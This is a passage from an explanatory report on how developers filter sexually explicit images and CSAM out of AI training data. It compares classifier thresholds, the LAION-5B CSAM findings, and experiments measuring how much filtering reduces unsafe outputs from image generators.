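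| | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Explicit pages caught | 14.0 million | 17.6 million | 19.4 million |
| Explicit pages missed | 6.0 million | 2.4 million | 0.6 million |
| Harmless pages removed | 0.5 million | 4.9 million | 29.4 million |
| Precision | 97% | 78% | 40% |
| Explicit share of what remains | 0.61% | 0.25% | 0.06% |

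Moving from the high threshold to the middle one removes a little over one harmless page for each extra explicit page caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one removes about 14 harmless pages for each. That may be too many for a developer who only wants explicit output to be rare, and even the low threshold leaves 600,000 explicit pages in the corpus.

The false positive rate is an assumption, because Mendu and colleagues report only precision and recall. If a tenth of their test pages were explicit, their figures would imply a rate of about 0.85 percent. But their test set probably had an unusually large share of borderline pages, so the rate on ordinary web pages could well be lower.

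An average false positive rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. If 0.5 percent of the billion pages are topical, as in Common Crawl, there are 5 million of them, about as many as the filter's 4.9 million false alarms. The filter could make its errors on scattered recipes and football reports, or it could remove nearly all the sex education in the corpus, and the false positive rate would be 0.5 percent either way. A developer who wants to protect sex education pages needs to measure the rate on them separately.

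Precision also drops when a simpler filter has already run, because fewer of the remaining pages are explicit. Suppose an address list has reduced the explicit share from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and the classifier then processes a billion of the remaining pages. With the same error rates as before, it catches 4.4 million explicit pages and wrongly removes almost 5 million harmless ones, so its precision is about 47 percent.

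### Hard cases

**Sex education.** One of HarmFormer's examples of a topical page is a university article on how pornography affects relationships. RefinedWeb's rules would probably accept the article's web address, which contains "pornography", because they match "porn" only as a separate word. They would reject an address containing "effects-of-porn". C4's rule would delete the article if it used a single listed word. HarmFormer's three labels are meant for pages like this one, but the published scores are for the toxic label, so they don't show how often the classifier labels sex education correctly.

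A judgment in a rape trial may quote explicit testimony. Blocking a list of adult sites, the crudest method, works best here because a court's website is unlikely to be on the list. A word list would probably delete the judgment. A sentence filter might remove the testimony but leave the legal reasoning that depends on it. HarmFormer could also wrongly flag the judgment, because court reports resemble the news reports that caused most of its false alarms.

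It is unclear whether a filter should remove romance novels, since a 90,000-word book with three explicit scenes is mostly not explicit. C4's rule deletes the whole book if it contains one word on its blocklist, while a classifier limited to the first 1,024 tokens scores only the opening pages and may well pass it. Splitting the book into pieces and using the highest score, as Maini and colleagues do with long texts, covers the whole book but increases the risk of a false positive. A novel of that length has well over 100 1,024-token pieces. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it would flag more than 40 percent of novels with no sex in them. On the scale that Maini and colleagues used, "mild romantic situations" are enough for a score of 1, so a filter that keeps only pages with a score of 0 would remove even a chaste romance.

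**Slang.** *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* trained a GPT model on 100 Spanish-language songs labelled by an expert. After a round of corrections, the model classified 87 percent of 30 new songs correctly with no false alarms, so it missed about 4 of the 15 explicit ones. In a separate comparison on about 50 songs, it agreed with the expert only 59 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for ordinary ChatGPT. The samples are tiny, but the results give little reason to trust a filter on sexual slang it hasn't been tested on.

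**Other languages.** HarmFormer was trained and tested on English pages. Address lists are easier to use across languages, because a pornography site's address identifies it in any language, but UT1 covers only some Japanese sites. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an additional list, which blocks any website where the share of pages with banned expressions exceeds a low, manually set limit. The developers put recall ahead of precision and acknowledge that their list includes many harmless websites.

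The developers of Fanar, a set of Arabic AI models from Qatar, used a system designed for Arabic to remove offensive language and adult content. *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that adult pages still got through. The team noticed them only later, among the pages that a classifier had rated lowest for educational value. The team removed all low-rated pages, about 20 percent of the data, which discarded a great deal of other text along with the remaining adult pages.

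## How are sexual images found in an image dataset?

Developers find sexual images mostly with classifiers that score the image itself, because word lists work only on text. They can also check an image's caption and the web address it came from. For CSAM they mainly use a different method, because they cannot lawfully collect examples to train and test an ordinary classifier.

### How OpenAI built the filters for DALL-E 2

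OpenAI has described step by step how it filtered DALL-E 2's training data to remove sexual images and graphic violence. The data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI had used the same approach for GLIDE, an earlier image generator.

OpenAI first wrote a specification of each category. It then gathered a few hundred examples of images that did and did not fit the specification, and trained a classifier on them. So few examples can't cover the beach photographs, classical nudes and underwear advertisements that a web collection is likely to contain. To get more labels, OpenAI used active learning, in which people label images that the classifier is likely to get wrong. If the images had been chosen at random, the effort would have gone mostly to landscapes and products that the classifier already handled well.

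To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly every explicit image, along with many harmless ones. People then labelled the flagged images. Because most were harmless, the labels helped train the classifier not to flag such images, and the labellers had to look at fewer disturbing pictures. But this technique did little to find explicit images the classifier was missing.

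To find which labelled explicit images its classifier tended to score as harmless, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled set, and tested each version on the images it had not trained on. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled images for the ones most similar to those the classifier missed, and had people label the results. If the classifier kept missing explicit drawings, for example, the search would find more drawings. But because the search starts from explicit images that people have already labelled, it may miss kinds of explicit images that the labelled set lacks.

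OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset with a low threshold, because it preferred deleting harmless images to keeping explicit ones. It reasoned that it could teach the model something new later by training it on more data, but that making a model forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledges that most of the removed images did not violate its policy. The filters also removed a larger share of the captions that mention women than of those that mention men. OpenAI did not give the filters' recall, so outsiders can't tell how many explicit images stayed in.

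### LAION's score

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, the non-profit organisation that released it, tried to remove illegal images but kept the pornography. It gave every image a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be NSFW, and classed about 3 percent of the images as NSFW. It let people who use the data choose their own threshold.

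The score depends on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists. LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022) is a small classifier that takes an image's embedding, which has 768 numbers, and returns the score. It doesn't process the image itself, so scoring takes little computation once the embeddings exist. LAION had spent a week computing the embeddings on 32 data-centre processors, and also used them to make the dataset searchable.

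LAION used CLIP to collect the training examples as well. It searched an earlier dataset for images whose embeddings were close to those of keywords for five categories: neutral images, drawings, pornography, hentai (sexual anime) and "sexy" images. Adding images from two collections of art and anime brought the total to about 682,000. The detector treats neutral images and drawings as safe and the other three categories as unsafe. People did not check all the labels, so the detector may have learned from CLIP's mistakes where it matched an image to the wrong keyword.

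Schuhmann and colleagues report that an earlier classifier, which LAION has since replaced, caught 96.45 percent of the unsafe images in a hand-checked test and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of the safe ones. Those rates don't apply to the later classifier on ordinary web images, because it flagged only 3 percent of all the images in LAION-5B, which is too few to include 8 percent of the safe ones.

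Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* lists the thresholds the company used for two versions of its image generator. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it removed images that scored above 0.1, including many that the detector rated as probably harmless. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that this filtering sharply reduced the number of people in the data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

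Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1, which it released a few weeks later. It trained version 2.0 for 55,000 more steps with the threshold at 0.1, then for another 155,000 with the threshold at 0.98. A step is one update to the model's parameters after a batch of images. By the model card's counts, about 8 percent of all the steps used to train version 2.1, including those for version 2.0, used the looser threshold. The card's section on training data mentions only the 0.1 threshold, while the 0.98 threshold appears in the opening paragraph.

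According to Stability AI, the looser filter still removed adult content and produced fewer false positives. But with its threshold of 0.98, the filter keeps an image that scores 0.9, and the company did not say how many explicit images score between 0.1 and 0.98.

LAION (2024) announced two editions of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. After looking at samples, LAION judged that a threshold of 0.45 eliminates most of the explicit images.

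| Training data | What the developer removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Scores above 0.1 | Not given in the model card |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, last 155,000 steps | Scores above 0.98 | Not given in the model card |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Scores above 0.45 | 3.04% |
| Re-LAION-5B research | Scores above 0.95, if keywords also looked suspicious | 1.12% |

Applying a threshold of 0.1 to all of LAION-5B would remove more than 3 percent of the images. Stability AI used only subsets, so the share it lost could be higher or lower.

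Some current tools still include LAION's detector. For example, NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data has an *NSFW Filter* that uses the detector to score images.

### Captions and vision-language models

DALL-E 2's filters and LAION's score both ignore the caption. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compares LAION's score with a text classifier's ratings of the captions and finds hateful captions on images that the score rates as safe. It suggests filtering images and text together. The paper tested for hate speech, but a filter that checks only images would also miss an obscene caption on an innocent picture.

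Some datasets have been checked in both ways. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of CC12M, a set of 12 million web images, ran commercial Google tools on both the images and the captions. The developers of RedCaps, a dataset drawn from Reddit, removed everything that users or moderators had marked NSFW, then ran a classifier on the rest.

Vision-language models, a newer kind of detector, take an image and a written question and answer in words. Like the language models that label text, they can follow a developer's own definition, and they can be given the image's caption too. They take far more computation than a small classifier. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, timed LLaVA-7B, a fairly small vision-language model, at 0.16 seconds per image, or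 about 6 images a second. LAION computed its CLIP embeddings at 312 images a second on the same type of processor.

Singla and colleagues used Google's Gemini, a vision-language model, to write new captions for 16 million images. Gemini's built-in safeguards also filtered out images that appeared to involve certain harms, such as harm to children. A developer who uses this method relies on Google's definitions of those harms and can't easily find out what they cover.

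### Known and unknown CSAM

Hash-matching lets developers find known CSAM without looking at it. Child-protection organisations that are legally allowed to hold the images compute hashes, or fingerprints, of them and share these with developers, who remove any matching images from their datasets.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, depends on every part of the file, so a copy that someone has resized or saved again gets a different hash and is missed. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on how the image looks, so slightly altered copies still match. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) notes that heavier changes can defeat perceptual matching too. Neither hash can identify a new image, because no organisation has yet added it to a list of known images.

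Perceptual hashes can also match harmless images. Singla and colleagues checked about 6 million images with PhotoDNA, found 92 matches and removed them all. They believe the matches were probably false positives because Gemini had not flagged them, but this is weak evidence, since Gemini could have missed them.

Finding new child sexual abuse material (CSAM) requires a classifier, but possession laws prevent researchers from collecting and labelling illegal images to train one, or publishing them as a test set. Gutfeter and colleagues worked with NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish public agency that handles reports of illegal material online. Only the agency's staff could view the illegal images. The researchers ran their models on an isolated server and received only aggregated results.

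One study divided the task between a model that estimates people's ages and a model that decides whether an image is sexually explicit, and tested the second. Nudity alone did not count as explicit. The best classifier classified 90.17 percent of the test images correctly, but the test set was very unlike a web dataset. About 64 percent of its 7,688 images were explicit, so a program that always answered "explicit" would have been right equally often. Nearly half of the remaining images were hard cases, such as non-sexual nudity. The result therefore gives little idea of how many images the classifier would miss, or wrongly remove, in a web dataset.

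The legal restrictions also made errors harder to correct. Gutfeter and colleagues could not check doubtful labels or see the illegal images that the classifier got wrong. They could study its mistakes only on lawful images, where it tended to flag people with food near their mouths, scenes with a bed and pictures of hands. Adult pornography was an imperfect substitute for the missing examples. Accuracy on the agency's images fell when they added only pornography to the training data, but adding it with ordinary photographs gave the best result.

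### CSAM in LAION-5B

Before releasing LAION-5B, LAION tried to remove illegal images using CLIP embeddings and keywords. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, found that many remained in the dataset (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023).

Thiel described the search in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). He began with the images most likely to be illegal, judging by their keywords and NSFW scores. He sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images, so his team did not have to download them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then reviewed the matches to confirm them.

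Thiel used the embeddings of confirmed images to search LAION-5B for similar ones, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA. For images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, he used a classifier built by Thorn and sent the highest-scoring images to the Canadian centre. He also compared the exact hashes in LAION's records with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

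404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts validated 1,008. The validated images are about one in 5.8 million entries. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the illegal images came from mainstream social media as well as popular adult video sites. A blocklist of adult sites would have missed some of them.

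The true number was probably higher, because about 30 percent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. Developers who had downloaded the dataset earlier may have received images that were gone by 2023. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION (2023) announced on December 19 that it was taking its datasets offline. It then obtained 14 million hashes from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, and others from Thiel. LAION compared them with hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023 and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside experts had validated.

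LAION presents 2,236 as an upper bound, since many of those links are probably dead, and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. But the figure covers only images that those organisations already knew about and whose files matched exactly. The dataset could still contain altered copies and images missing from the lists, so LAION's count doesn't rule out a larger total, though Thiel's estimate is only a guess.

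Thiel had pointed out that if a cleaned dataset were published, anyone could compare it with the old version, extract the deleted links, and use them as a directory of CSAM. LAION therefore deleted many other links at the same time. The research edition leaves out about 65 million entries, of which only about one in 29,000 is a suspected CSAM link.

LAION chose the research edition's threshold of 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99. LAION reports that the lowest score among them was 0.95, but according to its log, 92 samples from Thiel scored lower. The high scores suggest that a filter for lawful pornography would also remove most known CSAM. But Thiel's method may exaggerate this pattern, because he searched the high-scoring images first.

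LAION released Re-LAION-5B on August 30, 2024, with about 5.5 billion images and captions. LAION concluded that filters alone can't reliably keep CSAM out of web data, and advised other developers to obtain hash lists from child-protection organisations. Thiel had already argued that LAION could have removed all known CSAM from the original dataset by consulting such an organisation from the start. LAION's hash lists date from July 2024 at the latest, so Re-LAION-5B may contain images that the organisations have identified since then.

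### Finding children in ordinary images

The Thorn principles recommend that a dataset not contain both depictions of children and adult sexual content, so a developer can remove either one. Creţu and colleagues studied removing images of children, partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They included drawings of children and images that show only part of a child's body among the images to remove.

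Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods on two sets of captioned images that people had labelled. One had about 9,900 images of people, including 1,675 that showed a child, from CC3M, a collection of web images with cleaned-up captions. The other had about 2,000 images, including 237 that showed a child, from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures with human faces. The researchers left out the few images on which the labellers disagreed, which probably made the task slightly easier.

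Some methods estimate age from faces or bodies. Others analyze the image with a vision-language model, analyze the caption with the language model DeepSeek-V3, or search the caption for words such as "toddler". The table shows the method that found the most children in each group.

| Test images | Detector's input | Method | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
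| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | LLaVA-7B | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA-7B and a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions are unreliable on their own, but they reveal some children that the image detectors miss. A caption might identify a child whose face is hidden. The best method on CC3M gave LLaVA-7B both the image and the caption, and also flagged any image whose caption contained one of 556 terms. It matched these terms even inside longer words, so "brat" matched "celebration". Compared with LLaVA-7B on images alone, this method found about 100 more images of children and wrongly flagged about 2,000 more images without children.

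Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 together produced fewer false alarms on LAION-Face, but running them on all 34 million images would have cost about $23,400 and taken more than 32 years if they processed one image at a time. Creţu and colleagues instead chose LLaVA-7B with the word list for that dataset, which took nine days on eight data-centre processors. That combination found only 87.3 percent of the child images and left an estimated 519,000 in the data.

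Stronger vision-language models have come out since and may do better, though a high score on an easy test would not show this. Another team had reported that a vision-language model found 99.0 percent of children, but Creţu and colleagues point out that the test used only images of children whose captions contained words like "children" or "family".

The filter finds 93.9 percent of the images of children and misses about 6 percent. In a dataset of a billion images, if 7 percent showed children, as in CC3M, it would find about 65.7 million of the 70 million images of children and leave 4.3 million. On CC3M it removed 27.2 percent of the whole collection. At that rate it would delete 272 million of the billion images, about 206 million of them without a child. Applying the 35 percent false positive rate to the whole dataset would overstate this loss, because Creţu and colleagues measured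 that rate only on images of people.

Children would then appear in about 0.6 percent of the remaining images instead of 7 percent, but the 4.3 million images of children left may still be more than enough for a model to learn what a child looks like. A detector would have to find more than 99.998 percent of the images of children in a dataset of that size to leave fewer than 1,000. Running the same detector again wouldn't help, because it would miss the same images.

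## Does removal change what image generators produce?

Removing unsafe images from an image generator's training data makes it produce fewer of them, but it still produces some. The best evidence comes from *No Safe Dose* (2026). In that paper, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same generator repeatedly on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, whereas earlier comparisons used models that also differed in other ways.

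### A controlled experiment

The contamination rate is the share of a training dataset that a given classifier labels unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues started with 7.94 million captioned images that other generators had made. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that sorts unsafe images into nine categories, flagged about 96,000 of them, a contamination rate of 1.2 percent. Two of the categories are sexual content and nudity, and the others include violence, weapons and self-harm.

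The researchers made six more datasets from this one. They removed every flagged image from one, and duplicated flagged images in two others to raise their share to 5 percent and 9.6 percent. The other three were smaller. The researchers trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters on each dataset, using identical settings and the same number of training steps.

Each model then received 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning written to elicit images that a policy forbids. Many of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and the images made with them. LlavaGuard classified the generated images, and three other classifiers repeated the classification as a check.

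| Training images | Flagged images | Contamination rate | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
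| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

As the share of flagged images in the training data increased, the rate of unsafe outputs rose quickly at first and then leveled off. Going from no flagged images to 1.2 percent added about 4 percentage points, while going from 5 to 9.6 percent added less than 1. On harmless prompts, every model produced about 1 percent unsafe images, and the small differences between models followed no pattern.

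Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering removes about 35 percent of the risk from adversarial prompts. That figure compares the clean dataset with one with 5 percent unsafe images, to which they had added more than 300,000 duplicates of such images. A developer deciding whether to filter would start from the data as collected, and filtering that data lowers the rate from 22.8 to 18.3 percent, or by about a fifth. The larger figure might apply to a dirtier collection, but the experiment did not include a naturally collected dataset with that much unsafe material.

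The researchers repeated the comparison with other random seeds, which change the chance elements of training. Five models trained on the clean data averaged between 14.5 and 19.3 percent unsafe outputs, and five trained on the unmodified data averaged between 21.6 and 22.0 percent. The published grid of these results probably contains an error, because its first row and first column are identical for both datasets. But the gap was similar in a rerun on different hardware, with 15.6 percent for the clean data and 19.7 percent for the unmodified data, and in a model three times as large, with 16.3 and 19.7 percent. The larger model had only 3.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger generators.

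### The share of unsafe images matters more than their number

Models trained on the full dataset and on the one-million-image sample produced unsafe images at nearly the same rate. In both datasets 1.2 percent of the images were unsafe, although the full dataset contained eight times as many of them. When a dataset of one million images included all 96,000 flagged images, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent.

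This makes sense because each model processed about 25.6 million images, counting repeats, whatever the size of its dataset. If 9.6 percent of the dataset is unsafe, about 9.6 percent of what the model processes is unsafe. If a smaller dataset contains the same 96,000 unsafe images, the model processes each one more often.

Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long at a contamination rate of 0.6 percent, to separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of how often training repeats them. Its unsafe rate rose only slightly, from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. This was only one model, but the result suggests that longer training on the same mixture does not make the outputs less safe.

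This is fairly good news for a developer with a very large dataset. A filter may leave millions of explicit images in a dataset of billions, but their share of the data seems to predict how often the model produces such images better than their number does. The exception was the dataset of 100,000 images, whose model produced more unsafe images than models trained on larger datasets with the same contamination rate. The researchers suggest that the small dataset's lack of variety made the model worse in general.

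The model at 0.6 percent also gives some idea of how well an imperfect filter works. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, the unsafe rate was 20.0 percent with the unmodified data, 18.4 percent with half the flagged images removed, and 15.6 percent with all of them removed. Removing half the images produced a little over a third of the reduction that removing all of them did, though sampling error makes that fraction uncertain.

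The researchers also fitted a curve to the results from the seven datasets. With the contamination rate p and the unsafe output rate q both in percent, it is:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The first number is the unsafe rate at zero contamination, and the second is the most that contamination can add to it. If a filter caught 90 percent of the unsafe images in the unmodified dataset, contamination would fall from 1.2 to 0.12 percent. At that level, the curve gives an unsafe rate of about 17.3 percent, less than a percentage point above the rate for fully filtered data. This estimate is rough because the curve has four adjustable numbers and the datasets had only four distinct contamination rates, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. Also, none of the models had a contamination rate between 0 and 0.6 percent.

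### Sexual content responds more than other categories

The overall figures combine sexual images with violence, weapons and other material that a developer might not be trying to remove. The appendix to *No Safe Dose* gives results by category for the four large datasets. LlavaGuard puts each unsafe image in only one category, so the figures for sexual content and nudity can be added.

| Contamination rate | Sexual content | Nudity | Both together | All other categories |
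|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 16.7% |
| 9.6% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 17.4% |

Compared with the unmodified data, filtering cut sexual content and nudity together by about a third, from 7.7 to 5.1 percent of all 10,000 outputs. It cut everything else by about a ninth. Nudity fell by 40 percent and other sexual content by 25 percent. Across all seven datasets, these two categories also tracked the contamination rate most closely.

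Another classifier supports this, though it shows a smaller effect. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker targets sexual content and ignores violence, according to *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022). The checker flagged 12.0 percent of outputs as unsafe without filtering and 9.2 percent with it, a 23 percent reduction. With LlamaGuard-3 and ShieldGemma 2, which cover more kinds of harm, the measured reduction was about 16 percent. The Stable Diffusion checker also makes mistakes on sexual images, so a reduction of between a quarter and a third is a reasonable summary.

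Friedrich and colleagues suggest that removal reduces sexual content strongly because a model needs visual examples to learn what a naked body looks like. Hate and humiliation depend more on the meaning of a scene, which a model can assemble from ordinary people and objects. Weapons don't fit this explanation well. They are easy to recognise and made up 37.5 percent of the flagged training images, yet removing all the flagged images lowered generated weapon images by only 0.8 points. Perhaps the remaining training images still contained plenty of harmless pictures of guns and knives.

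Unlike a pornography filter, the experiment removed all nine categories at once, so the results don't show exactly what removing only the sexual images would have done. Sexual content and nudity made up only about 0.5 percent of the unmodified dataset, whereas LAION's detector classed about 3 percent of LAION-5B as unsafe for work. The classifiers differ, but a web dataset with more explicit material might benefit more from filtering.

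The researchers did not train or test on CSAM or NCII, and "unsafe" means only that a classifier flagged the image.

### Measured image quality did not fall

Filtering had no clear effect on image quality in *No Safe Dose*. One standard measure, FID, compares the statistical features of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. The model trained on clean data scored 28.1, and the one trained on unmodified data scored 27.9. Measures of how well images match their prompts and how much people would like them also barely changed.

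The test used captions of everyday scenes, so a model could lose the ability to draw nudes for an anatomy lesson without any effect on its score. The filter tested removed only 1.2 percent of the images, while the filters for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 also removed many harmless images. The result shows that a developer can remove a small share of images with little loss of measured quality, but not that this holds for every filter.

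### Why clean data still leads to unsafe images

After training on data in which nothing was flagged, the model still produced unsafe images for 16.6 percent of the prompts. The rate was higher for nudity prompts. In a check on 4,000 prompts, 154 nudity prompts led to an unsafe image. The sample should include about 400 nudity prompts, so that is nearly four in ten. The rate for prompts about other sexual content was about one in six.

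The residual rate may be due to unsafe training images that LlavaGuard missed. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, another 14.7 percent of the clean dataset, and trained a new model. The rate fell only to 13.6 percent.

They also point out that most of the other classifiers agreed on an unsafe label for only 1.0 percent of the clean dataset, which they consider far too little to explain the residual rate. That argument is weaker than the retraining result, because their experiment shows that a contamination rate of 1.2 percent can add 4 points. Images that all four classifiers miss could also remain after the stricter filter.

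The residual rate might have been a quirk of training on images made by other generators, so the researchers also trained a model on about 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had passed. Its unsafe rate was 23.1 percent, higher than the 20.6 percent for the model trained on unfiltered synthetic images. The source of the images made more difference than filtering did. The researchers did not train a matching model on unfiltered web images, so the experiment does not show how much filtering would help with the kind of data that LAION and many developers collect.

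A text-to-image model has a text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, and another component that generates an image from those numbers. Developers usually take the text encoder from an existing model and leave it unchanged, so it may have learned about sex from text or images that they never filtered.

The default encoder in *No Safe Dose* was T5-Gemma, a language model from Google. Replacing it with CLIP lowered the residual rate from 16.6 to 14.7 percent. Combining filtering with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained further to weaken its representation of unsafe concepts, gave the lowest rate, 9.6 percent. With Safe-CLIP and the unmodified data, the rate was 13.0 percent, so changing the encoder reduced unsafe outputs more than filtering the images did. An earlier paper, *Safe-CLIP* (2023), reported that using this encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced inappropriate images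 by 13.5 points on one set of prompts and 22.6 points on another.

Friedrich and colleagues also looked for a simple signal in T5-Gemma that made the model produce unsafe images. They averaged the encoder's output for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference, and removed that component from the encoder's output for new prompts. This did not lower the unsafe rate, which was 15.6 percent before and 16.8 percent after. An encoder can still contribute to unsafe images in more complicated ways, as the Safe-CLIP result shows.

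The researchers conclude that the part of the model that draws images can combine harmless elements into unsafe ones. For example, a model might learn skin from portraits and body shapes from swimwear photographs. Their conclusion is plausible, but they reach it mostly by ruling out other explanations. Creţu and colleagues tested recombination directly, using children wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for CSAM.

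The measured rate of remaining unsafe images also depends heavily on the classifier. For the same images from the model trained on clean data, the four classifiers gave rates from 9.2 to 19.3 percent. Their results may differ most on adversarial prompts, which tend to produce suggestive or partly dressed figures close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. All four classifiers found fewer unsafe images with the clean data than with the unmodified data.

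Filtering made the model less likely to produce unsafe images but did not remove its ability to do so, and users who retry a prompt are more likely to get one. The researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each on a model trained on clean data. For 57 percent of the prompts, no attempt produced an unsafe image. For 40 percent, some attempts did, and for 2 percent, every attempt did. A single attempt produced an unsafe image about 16 percent of the time, but someone who tried each prompt 16 times could get one from more than four in ten prompts.

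### Further training on safe images

Developers often train a generator further after pretraining to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this to all seven models using Alchemist, a collection of about 3,350 high-quality images. Every model became more likely to produce unsafe images, even though the four classifiers flagged none of the images in Alchemist.

The rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent for the model trained on clean data and from 20.6 to 26.6 percent for the model trained on unmodified data. The researchers emphasise that the clean model kept most of its advantage over the model trained at 9.6 percent contamination, with the gap narrowing from 9.8 to 6.9 points. But its advantage over the model trained on unmodified data shrank by about two-thirds, from 4 points to 1.3. The remaining difference is only about twice the sampling error.

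This further training was rather extreme, because the models went through the same small collection about 1,600 times. When the researchers repeated that schedule on other hardware with the Safe-CLIP model, its images degraded into artefacts that the classifier flagged. A much shorter run avoided the problem and still raised the clean model's unsafe rate by 8.7 percentage points. The Safe-CLIP model's rate rose by 9.4 points, from 9.2 to 18.6 percent, but remained well below the default-encoder model's rate.

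A likely reason is that the further training made all of the images more realistic. The original model may have drawn some nude figures so badly that the classifier didn't detect them. If so, part of the apparent safety came from poor image quality. A developer who filters the pretraining data and measures the result before post-training may overestimate how much the filter will help in the finished product.

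Making a generator faster can have a similar effect. Many generators turn random noise into an image over dozens of steps, and developers train faster versions that need only a few. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) compared two such versions with the originals on 1,000 prompts for sexual images. A nudity detector flagged 32.3 percent of the images from the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 24.3 percent from the original. For FLUX, the figures were 32.8 and 25.6 percent. Fewer steps seem to be part of the cause, because cutting the original FLUX model from 50 steps to 16 without further training raised its rate to 28.1 percent.

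### GLIDE: removing people altogether

OpenAI had tried a much broader filter in 2021. *GLIDE* (2021) describes how the company removed images of people, as well as many violent images and hate symbols, from a dataset of several hundred million images. It then trained a small, 300-million-parameter version of its GLIDE generator on what remained. OpenAI wanted to know whether it could safely publish this model's parameters.

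OpenAI's testers tried a set of adversarial prompts on a 300-million-parameter model trained without images of people, and never got a recognisable image of a human. This is the strongest result for data filtering in image generation. It makes sense that removing all people would work better than removing only naked ones, because a model trained on millions of images of clothed people has already learned most of what it needs to draw a nude. But OpenAI's paper does not compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and a model that small might have drawn people poorly even without filtering.

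The filter also left the generator unable to draw people. Creţu and colleagues point out that this makes it far less general than any commercial or open model.

OpenAI also found a possible way around the filter. Its testers used a version of CLIP trained on unfiltered data to steer the model's output, and got some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images. Using CLIP to steer a different public generator gave images of about the same quality, so much of the ability probably came from CLIP. Filtering one component's training data does not remove what another component has learned, as the text encoder tests in *No Safe Dose* also suggest.

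### Stable Diffusion before and after filtering

Before *No Safe Dose*, most of the evidence on sexual content came from comparing versions of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained versions 1.4 and 1.5 without the kind of adult-content filter it used for versions 2.0 and 2.1.

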